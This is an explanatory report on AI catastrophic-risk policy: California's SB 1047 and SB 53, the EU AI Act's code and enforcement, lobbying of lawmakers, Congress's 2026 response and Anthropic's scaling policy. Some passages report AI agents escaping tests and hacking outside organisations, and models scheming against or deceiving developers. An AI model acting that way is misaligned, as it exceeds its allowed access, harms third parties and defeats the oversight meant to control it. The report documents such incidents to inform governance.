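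The group also reported how much had changed since the veto. Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training make weapons. OpenAI expected its models would soon give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and its o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Much of this evidence came from the companies, which is one reason the group wanted outsiders to check it. The group drew the same lesson from tobacco and oil companies, which had known more about the harm from their products than they told the public. Some commenters found this comparison unfair to AI companies, which had published safety policies voluntarily.

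The group's advice on thresholds partly answered Newsom's objection about size. A threshold based on tested capabilities or on the number of users would follow the risk more closely than one based on computing power. But a developer can estimate computing power before training begins, whereas it can test a model only after training and count users only after release. A law that requires precautions during training therefore needs a measure available early. Bommasani and colleagues thought computing power could serve as a first filter but should not be the only test, partly because developers now improve models by using more computing power to run them as well as to train them. They advised against thresholds based on a company's size, since small firms can build influential models.

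### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws. At first the bill mainly contained whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster, both kept from SB 1047. In July, a month after the final report, he added safety disclosures and incident reporting. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

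| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that cost over $100 million and took over 10^26 computing operations to train | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
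| Main duties | Take reasonable care; be able to shut models down; pay for yearly outside audits | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days |
| Liability | The state could sue over harm caused by a violation | No new liability for harm |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

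Under SB 1047, a company that used $1 billion of computing power to train a model could have faced a $100 million penalty for its first violation, a hundred times the maximum penalty under SB 53. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 a "weaker sequel".

Both bills use a much lower threshold than researchers do. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, whereas Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold for a global catastrophe was 10 million deaths. The lower threshold is useful in law because it lets a state require precautions without deciding whether a model might end civilisation. It also means a company can comply by preparing for an event the size of a large industrial accident.

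Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, says SB 53 adopts key elements of the working group's report. The law left out several others.

| What the working group favoured | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Publishing safety practices, security practices and test results | Requires all three, with some secrets withheld |
| Publishing where training data comes from and how people use models | Nothing |
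| Risk assessment by independent third parties | Makes companies disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Legal protection for outside researchers who test models | Nothing |
| Protection for whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors | Protects employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Incident reports, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | Sets up both, through the state's Office of Emergency Services |
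| Thresholds that follow risk and are easy to update | Uses computing power and revenue; a state department advises the legislature on changes |

The experts in the working group did not control what legislators did with their advice. In the summer of 2025 an Assembly committee added yearly third-party audits from 2030, which implemented the working group's recommendation, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The California Legislature's (2025) summary of the bill as amended on 5 September no longer mentions the audits. Legislators also dropped a plan to let the attorney general adjust which companies the law covered, a power that a statement in support of the bill had attributed to the group's report. The working group had finished its job by then and had no vote on either change.

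### Whether the report changed minds

There is good evidence that the report changed the text of Wiener's bill. The bill had few safety duties before June 2025 and gained several of the report's proposals within a month of the report's release. Most claims of influence lack a dated comparison like this, including CSER's claim about the European Commission's white paper.

It is harder to show that the report changed Newsom's mind. He had already written in his veto message that he wanted safety protocols, and his objection that the vetoed bill covered only the largest models applies at least as strongly to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 has the same limit, and it reserves its main duties for companies with high revenues, which his own experts had advised against. Like the vetoed bill, it doesn't consider whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. The clearest differences between the bills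 are that SB 53 has lower penalties, no audits and no new liability. These probably explain his signature better than the reasons he gave for the veto.

The report seems to have given at least the governor political cover for a weaker bill, because he could say he had waited for the evidence. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests the report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener. Trade groups including TechNet still opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, according to the California State Assembly analysis from September. The governor had sided with the industry a year before, so he needed some reason to act differently. The companies' own warnings about biological weapons may also have persuaded him. An early memo from his office setting out which duties he would accept would help distinguish between these explanations.

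### Enforcement, New York and Washington

Many AI companies had already published safety frameworks, so SB 53 largely required what they were already doing. The main change is that the state can now fine a company for breaking its published promises. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains.

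The public will learn little from these reports because the office will publish only anonymous totals of the incidents, starting in 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without audits, the attorney general will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion to discover violations. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that compliance with compulsory reporting is often low, as it is for reporting reactions to vaccines.

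The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. A company that loses control of a model must report it if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and hacked other organisations. No injuries were reported, so even these cases might not clearly qualify.

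New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Hochul and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to SB 53 by removing the ban and lowering the maximum fine to $3 million. New York set a stricter deadline than California for reporting incidents (72 hours) and planned a dedicated oversight office. The law takes effect in January 2027.

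Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. When California's working group published its report in June 2025, Congress was debating a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so whether California's rules are overridden depends on judges and Congress. SB 53 could also coexist with federal rules, because it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept reports made under a federal standard instead of its own.

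### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities or reach could seriously harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also add models based on their capabilities or number of users, which is closer to what the Californian experts recommended. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

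The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the Commission had a code of practice drafted. It appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs in September 2024. Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Rishi Bommasani, later a lead writer of the California report, was a vice-chair for transparency. About 1,000 people and organisations took part, though companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the chairs.

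The chairs shortened the list of systemic risks as they revised the text. The first draft, in November 2024, named six: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of AI to automate AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, required companies to assess only four of these in every case. Discrimination had moved to a list of further risks to consider, and automated research no longer had its own heading. Civil rights groups therefore lost more than researchers on catastrophic risk did. The drafts do not show whether the chairs' own interests, pressure from companies or a wish for a shorter text explain the changes.

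The final code appeared in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to it and Meta refused, according to TechBriefly. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Companies had much better access to the Commission than anyone else while governments were negotiating the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023. Industry had 84, civil society 12 and academics one. Google alone had 10. The figures appear in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of a think tank that lobbies on AI risk. Meetings are an imperfect measure of influence, since the Act still imposed duties that many companies disliked. Even so, the imbalance may explain why the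 drafting of the code mattered to researchers, who had almost no voice in these meetings but could write the text as chairs.

### The Commission's first cases

The duties on developers applied from August 2025, but the Commission had to wait another year for its full powers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that it planned to rely on alerts from a scientific panel in the meantime. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when the powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so this safeguard was missing for most of the year.

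The Commission's AI Office can now demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce its risks, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office can insist on access to models, which Britain's AI Security Institute has to request from companies. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it will begin with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions are not enough. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

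The AI Office faced its first test after the summer's escapes, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both developers voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

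The companies may have a strong legal defence. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. OpenAI has said that a research model used only inside the company played the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. On this reading of the Act, the Commission has no authority over an experiment that goes wrong before a model goes on the market.

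The first of two main replies is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a real company has affected the real world. But this limit on the exemption was written for planned trials, so a court might not apply it to an accident. The second reply is that developers must assess a model's risks throughout its development, and an escape may show that they did this badly. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking take this view. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that the Act can cover models a company never releases.

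If the companies' interpretation of the EU law prevails, its larger fines will not apply to some of the most serious dangers, because a model can escape or help build its successor before anyone sells it. California's law is weaker, but it explicitly requires reports on risks from internal use.

### What an official appointment gives an expert

Appointed experts can put their ideas directly into rules. The EU's scientific panel has 60 members, and a simple majority can issue an alert that allows the Commission to investigate a model, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A third of the members can ask the Commission to demand information from a company. A campaigner with the same evidence can only publish it or ask for a meeting. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to build CSER, and many other safety researchers are among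 the members named in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, the monitoring of models and self-improving AI. Self-improving AI had previously lost its own heading in the code.

Appointment also restricts what experts can say. Panel members sign a confidentiality declaration, so one who read something alarming in OpenAI's replies could warn the AI Office but not the public. The Californian experts could not endorse a bill without losing the neutrality that made their report useful to Newsom. The essay on political will claims that organisations working on AI risk often censor themselves to stay acceptable to officials, and its author admits to self-censorship. It also quotes a campaigner's complaint that an update to Bengio's international report left out superintelligence and existential risk. Campaigners who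 want meetings with officials therefore face some of this pressure, but they can speak out without giving up an official role.

Officials have also often appointed the same people. Bengio, the governance researcher Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, all reviewed the draft California report and now sit on the European panel. Bengio and Anderljung also helped lead the drafting of the code that the panel will help enforce. They know the subject well, but similar conclusions in California and Brussels are weaker confirmation than they would be if they came from two separate groups of experts.

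Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but the bill gave him more reason to appoint a working group because he had to justify the veto. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had campaigned for SB 1047, went on to sponsor SB 53 and could cite the governor's own experts in support of it.

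## Lawmakers and warnings that AI could cause extinction

Unlike the experts Governor Newsom asked for advice, campaigners who think AI could cause human extinction usually approach legislators who have never thought about the subject. ControlAI, a British campaign group, began approaching parliamentarians in London in late 2024 and later approached lawmakers in Washington.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

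*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025), written by one of the group's policy advisers, gives the most detailed account. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 the adviser, usually with a colleague, briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

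At first the adviser looked for members with a known interest in AI, but this was slow. Unsolicited messages worked better than expected, but the adviser had to keep following up because members receive far more mail than they can answer. Many welcomed a 45-minute briefing because they had nobody to research the subject for them. An MP typically employs three to five people, many of whom deal mainly with constituents, and some peers have no staff.

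About 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and mostly used chatbots for small tasks such as working on a speech. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. These members knew little about the danger, rather than having weighed and dismissed it. Their ignorance fits the shortage of "bandwidth" that one of Nathan and Hyams' interviewees described.

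The adviser opened by showing members the one-sentence statement of 2023 and the names of the scientists and company heads who had signed it, because a campaigner's own claim that AI could cause extinction carries little authority. Some members suspected the executives of exaggerating to attract investors. The adviser replied that scientists with no such interest agreed with the executives, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. The adviser then explained that developers train AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so they don't fully understand the result.

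Research played a small part in these meetings. The adviser sometimes mentioned an experiment in which AI models schemed against their developers' intentions, often through an article about it in *The Times*. Members also saw a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them.

A third of the lawmakers then agreed to support the campaign publicly, although people had told the group at the start that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded. A member's party mattered less than whether they had a technical background or had worked on regulation before.

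These figures come from ControlAI itself, and members who accept a meeting are probably more open to its message than those who don't. For example, if one in five of the members it approached had agreed to meet, the supporters would be only about 7% of those it contacted.

The totals have grown since. By March 2026, ControlAI (2026) had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside evaluation that uses ControlAI's own count, reports 125 British supporters in early May. Fewer than 50 of them were MPs, or about 7% of the House of Commons. The campaign seems to work about as well in Canada. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026), who leads ControlAI's work there, reports briefing more than 135 lawmakers, nearly a third of Parliament,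 and winning more than 40 public supporters.

British supporters of ControlAI's campaign have agreed to less than the group wants. In its *Campaign Statement*, they warn that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and they ask the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise for the election, so a Labour MP could sign the statement by agreeing with the party's own pledge. ControlAI itself wants a regulator that would license the training of large models and the operation of large computing clusters, and could forbid superintelligence altogether.

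Some supporters also needed little persuading. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Lord Browne as one of the campaign's leaders. He had endorsed *Future Proof* and testified to CSER's influence years earlier.

ControlAI says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Lawyers also helped it draft a full bill, which it presented to Downing Street. The debates and hearings brought attention to the issue, but ministers have not adopted the bill. A good test of the briefings would compare the speeches and written questions of members the group briefed early with those of similar members it briefed a year later.

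### Fellows and lobbyists in Washington

In the United States, donors connected with effective altruism had already tried a less public approach. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, funded by Open Philanthropy, placed fellows with technical knowledge in congressional offices and federal agencies. The Politico article *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described effective altruists in Congress, agencies and think tanks pressing for licences for AI companies, new reporting rules, restrictions on open-source models and a pause in development. Critics thought that people paid by such donors were skewing the debate towards the donors' fears.

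Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute replied that lawmakers could not treat AI as just another technology issue, because they had less time than with earlier ones. Her reply defends the fellows' sense of urgency but doesn't answer the complaint about who paid them. The shortage of technical staff is a better defence. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has long placed scientists in the same kinds of offices, and few people object. But its fellows come from every branch of science, whereas the newer donors had strong views about one technology. A researcher could settle the matter by checking whether offices with these fellows proposed different AI bills from similar offices without them.

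The fellows did not win over Congress. AI companies hired their own lobbyists, and by 2024 both leaders of the House's AI task force were doubtful about strict rules, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, also from Politico. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path". Ted Lieu, a Democrat, said that fear of frontier models was not enough to justify a law, and that he would first need to be shown the specific danger it was meant to prevent. Two years later, each was sponsoring an AI safety bill.

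By 2026 campaigners were also trying to reach the public and Donald Trump's supporters. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a publicity drive in which AI safety groups sponsored social media posts and trained online creators. Jeffrey Ladish, a researcher who took part, had appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders in a widely watched video about superhuman AI. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter from a campaign called Humans First, asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. Effective altruists had helped to start the campaign, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that some of Trump's allies therefore wondered if it was "astroturf", a donors' project posing as a popular movement.

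### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Congress was paying little attention to these warnings in early September 2026, and the Senate was in recess until 14 September. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026), published on 4 September, contrasted politicians' silence with a run of bad news. OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face that summer was already public, and Reuters revealed the same day that other OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May.

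Four days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, warned on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026).

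By the end of that week, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, joined by a handful of Republicans, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said the country needed AI to flourish.

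One senior Democrat on a House committee, who spoke anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. ControlAI's experience suggests otherwise, but the two accounts are compatible because the lawmaker was judging someone who arrives with an alarming forecast, an approach ControlAI's adviser had learned to avoid. Despite rejecting the warning, the lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, because it would save their own staff from having to study the subject.

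Republican leaders were unmoved. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch a week after Coxon's post. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to lead.

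### What set off the response

Neither AI incidents nor insider warnings had produced this reaction on their own. The Hugging Face attack had been public for weeks when Irwin described Congress as quiet, and by May 2025 several members of AI safety teams, particularly at OpenAI, had already resigned after losing trust in their employers. In September 2026, legislators for the first time heard an insider's warning soon after AI agents had attacked real organisations.

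This explanation is plausible but not certain, because several other events happened around the same time. The news about the German website came out four days before Coxon's post, and OpenAI had released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, the evening before that. Members were also about to face an election. The response might have come without Coxon, though perhaps more slowly.

Coxon's effect on legislation is harder to establish than his effect on attention. Sanders and a House Democrat, Greg Casar, had announced their bill to ban superintelligence before he spoke. Three senators were negotiating another bill, and LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people who knew about the talks told Semafor his resignation was a large part of the motive. But aides told Roll Call that the senators' bill built on one that two of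 them had got through a committee in the previous Congress, so Coxon may have revived the proposal but did not give them the idea.

Research had a less direct effect. Coxon reported no new experiment, and his evidence was his colleagues' beliefs. Those beliefs rest partly on research, but legislators responded because the people who held them were building the technology. Campaigners had already prepared some lawmakers for his warning, since Sanders had made his video with Ladish and ControlAI had visited more than 90 congressional offices. With a list of those offices, researchers could check whether their members spoke up more often than others in September.

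On 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He reminded the senators that about a thousand agents had attacked Hugging Face, and said that companies that automated their research would have groups of agents hundreds of times larger. The senators could use this familiar incident to picture what he was forecasting, but it did not make the 50% figure more reliable.

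### The bills

Legislators had several proposals to choose from by late September, but none had enough support to pass.

| Main sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; block state laws on AI development for three years |
| Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control |
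| Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models; let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown |
| Sanders (independent) and Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules |
| John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Unpublished in mid-September |

Some safety campaigners dislike Obernolte and Trahan's bill, which resembles California's SB 53, because it would override state laws. Hawley wanted to formalize testing that the administration was already doing. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote.

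The Sanders and Casar bill goes furthest. Developers would have to submit plans before building a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ban would also cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. This could apply to models already on sale, since models have deceived people in experiments and Anthropic earlier warned about weapons. The ban's effect would depend on how much deception or help with weapons counted, which is both a technical and a political question.

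Even groups that share Sanders's fears were divided. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Trump, meanwhile, told the UN General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China and that whoever won the race to superintelligence would win overall.

By early December Congress had enacted none of these proposals, and Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* describes AI bills as still in committee. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The binding rules on catastrophic risk from frontier AI still come from American states and the European Union.

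### Campaign money and the midterm elections

AI companies, investors and safety campaigners tried to influence who would write the next laws. Super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million up to 6 November, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on an election if it does not coordinate with a candidate. Groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million. Their largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million, about 61% of the total.

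*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, June 2026) traced the campaign's rival spending to divisions within the AI industry, not just to conflict between the industry and its critics. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) makes a related complaint about organisations that warn the public of AI's dangers. Voters have reason to check what groups with such funding tell them, as they would with a group funded by Andreessen.

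Two of the groups that wanted stricter rules campaigned against 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. The campaigns may not have caused these defeats, because Democrats won both houses of Congress, and a national swing can defeat many candidates at once. The groups may also have chosen opponents who were already likely to lose. Polls of those races from before and after the advertising would be better evidence of its effect.

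In an exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their decision. The question combined the two subjects, so a voter worried about electricity bills would have given the same answer as one worried about extinction. In local votes on data centres, 40 of 41 measures went against the industry. Voters clearly wanted limits on AI companies, but the results do not show how many were worried about extinction.

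### Plans for the next Congress

Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will gain the power to subpoena witnesses and documents when they take control on 3 January 2027. AI safety became an issue in the contest to lead Senate Democrats. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking them to have a plan ready on the first day. In the letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he proposed independent evaluation of AI models and a select committee on AI. He also suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without people in control.

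Van Hollen responded with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation, developer liability and a joint committee of both houses (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Several other Democrats had proposed a special committee in September. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, calls for a joint committee because of the danger from automated AI research.

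A special committee could give Congress the expertise that individual offices lack. However, such committees often investigate and recommend while permanent committees write the bills, and some House members already worry about conflicts between special and permanent committees. A special committee without the power to send bills to the floor would mainly produce assessments.

The president is a larger obstacle. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. Democrats would then need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and at least 11 to reach the two-thirds majority that overrides a veto. The Republicans Hawley, Moran and Obernolte have sponsored safety bills, but voting to override a president of their own party would be much harder. A modest testing law that Trump might sign has a better chance than a ban on superintelligence.

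### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics on the left think that warnings of extinction help the companies that make AI. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to overlook data centres and AI in war while executives get rich. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why Congress does not just use existing laws. They also suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because the companies are spending so much money. The British science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect*, arguing that the industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity.

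Ball's claim does not fit the history well. Bostrom was writing about extinction in 2002, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, though company heads have since done much to spread the idea. It is reasonable to suspect executives of a financial motive, although a company can profit from a warning that is true. The suspicion is weaker for Coxon, who gave up his shares.

The American record so far gives little support to Lennard's objection about attention. In the week after Coxon's post, the only AI-related bill that Johnson planned to bring to the House floor was about data centres. Hickenlooper wrote about jobs, energy bills and farmers' water before catastrophe, and Van Hollen's plan also covers the cost of data centres. Democrats seem to have added talk of extinction to their plans without dropping these concerns. Lennard has a stronger case on military AI, since none of the September bills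 in the table is mainly about weapons.

The two sets of concerns could still compete for Congress's limited time in 2027. How much they compete depends on the remedy. Independent testing and liability for developers could reduce both ordinary and catastrophic harm. A long fight over a ban on superintelligence would not help a town with a water shortage, and it would not reduce the risk of extinction either if Trump vetoed the ban.

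### Political will and research

Many campaigners think political will is now scarcer than research, a conclusion stated in the title of the essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. They reason that AI companies profit from taking risks with other people's safety, and that everyone involved already understands this. Another paper on the problem would not change the companies' incentives, but pressure from voters and legislators might.

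ControlAI's meetings support this view, because most of the members had never heard arguments that researchers had been publishing for years. The slow progress of simple measures also supports it. Experts in California recommended independent assessment of AI models in 2025, and Britain's government promised a law in 2024, but neither proposal has become law. More research on whether testing is useful would probably not have changed that.

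The shortage is different for more ambitious measures. One reader who replied to leticiagarcia's account also meets policy makers, and increasingly found that they understood the danger but did not know what to do about it. With a kill switch, for example, a developer can turn off a model on its own computers, but not the copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, or a copy that an agent has moved to someone else's server. A pause that included China would need inspections that both governments trusted. A legislator ready to vote for either measure would still need someone to work out these details.

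Timing also matters. Congress already had a plan for finding asteroids when a comet hit Jupiter in 1994. When dozens of legislators suddenly wanted to act on AI in September 2026, they had no comparable plan that both parties accepted.

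## How AI companies use research on catastrophic risk

Congress had no agreed plan for frontier AI in September 2026, but the companies building it had been publishing their own for three years. These plans, called frontier safety frameworks, tie a company's safeguards to the dangerous capabilities its models may develop. The idea came from a small research group, and three leading companies adopted it within a year. It is less clear whether the frameworks change what a company does when following them is expensive.

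### From a proposal to company policy

In 2023 ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, was advising companies on what it called responsible scaling policies. "Scaling" here means making models more capable. The group is now called METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, and METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains the idea. A company would decide in advance which capabilities its safeguards could handle, and would stop if tests showed that its models had gone beyond them. METR wanted each policy to cover five things:

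- limits: the test results that would make it unsafe to continue
- protections: the safeguards that the company needs in the meantime
- evaluation: a procedure for catching early warning signs
- response: readiness to pause if safeguards fall behind
- accountability: ways for outsiders to check what the company does and to criticise changes to the policy

Suppose a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a pathogen. The company would have to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. If it could not block that help, it would not use the model, even internally. If it could not keep out thieves, it would stop developing such models until its security improved.

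METR hoped that people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was could support the same policy, because development would continue if the tests found no danger and halt if they did. The policy depends on good tests, and METR admitted that nobody was sure they could build tests that caught real warning signs without constant false alarms. METR also expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and did not want them to replace regulation.

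Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's article. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Days later, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

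The evidence of influence is better here than in most cases. METR was already consulting companies when the first policy came out, Anthropic used METR's term for it, and the later frameworks have the same basic structure. People also brought the idea into Anthropic. METR thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with framing the proposal, and two years later he and three others wrote Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models. But the proposal was also easy for companies to accept. The Future of Life Institute's open letter had asked them to halt for six months, whereas METR's plan let them continue until a test revealed a problem.

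### How one framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and the automation of research. Automated AI research could make all the other dangers develop very quickly. For that threshold, the policy works like this:

1. **Threshold.** Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. This means that the company observes or expects twice the earlier rate of progress, that automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and that the trend seems likely to lead to more acceleration.
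2. **Test.** Staff assess the evidence and publish a risk report every three to six months. They must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model is significantly riskier, in this respect or through misalignment, than any they have analysed in public.
3. **Safeguards.** Anthropic plans to log and analyse all its critical AI development work, examine its models for dangerous behaviour, run ambitious security projects, and have an outside expert review its risk reports.
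4. **Decision.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may train or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board.
5. **Exceptions.** If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust.

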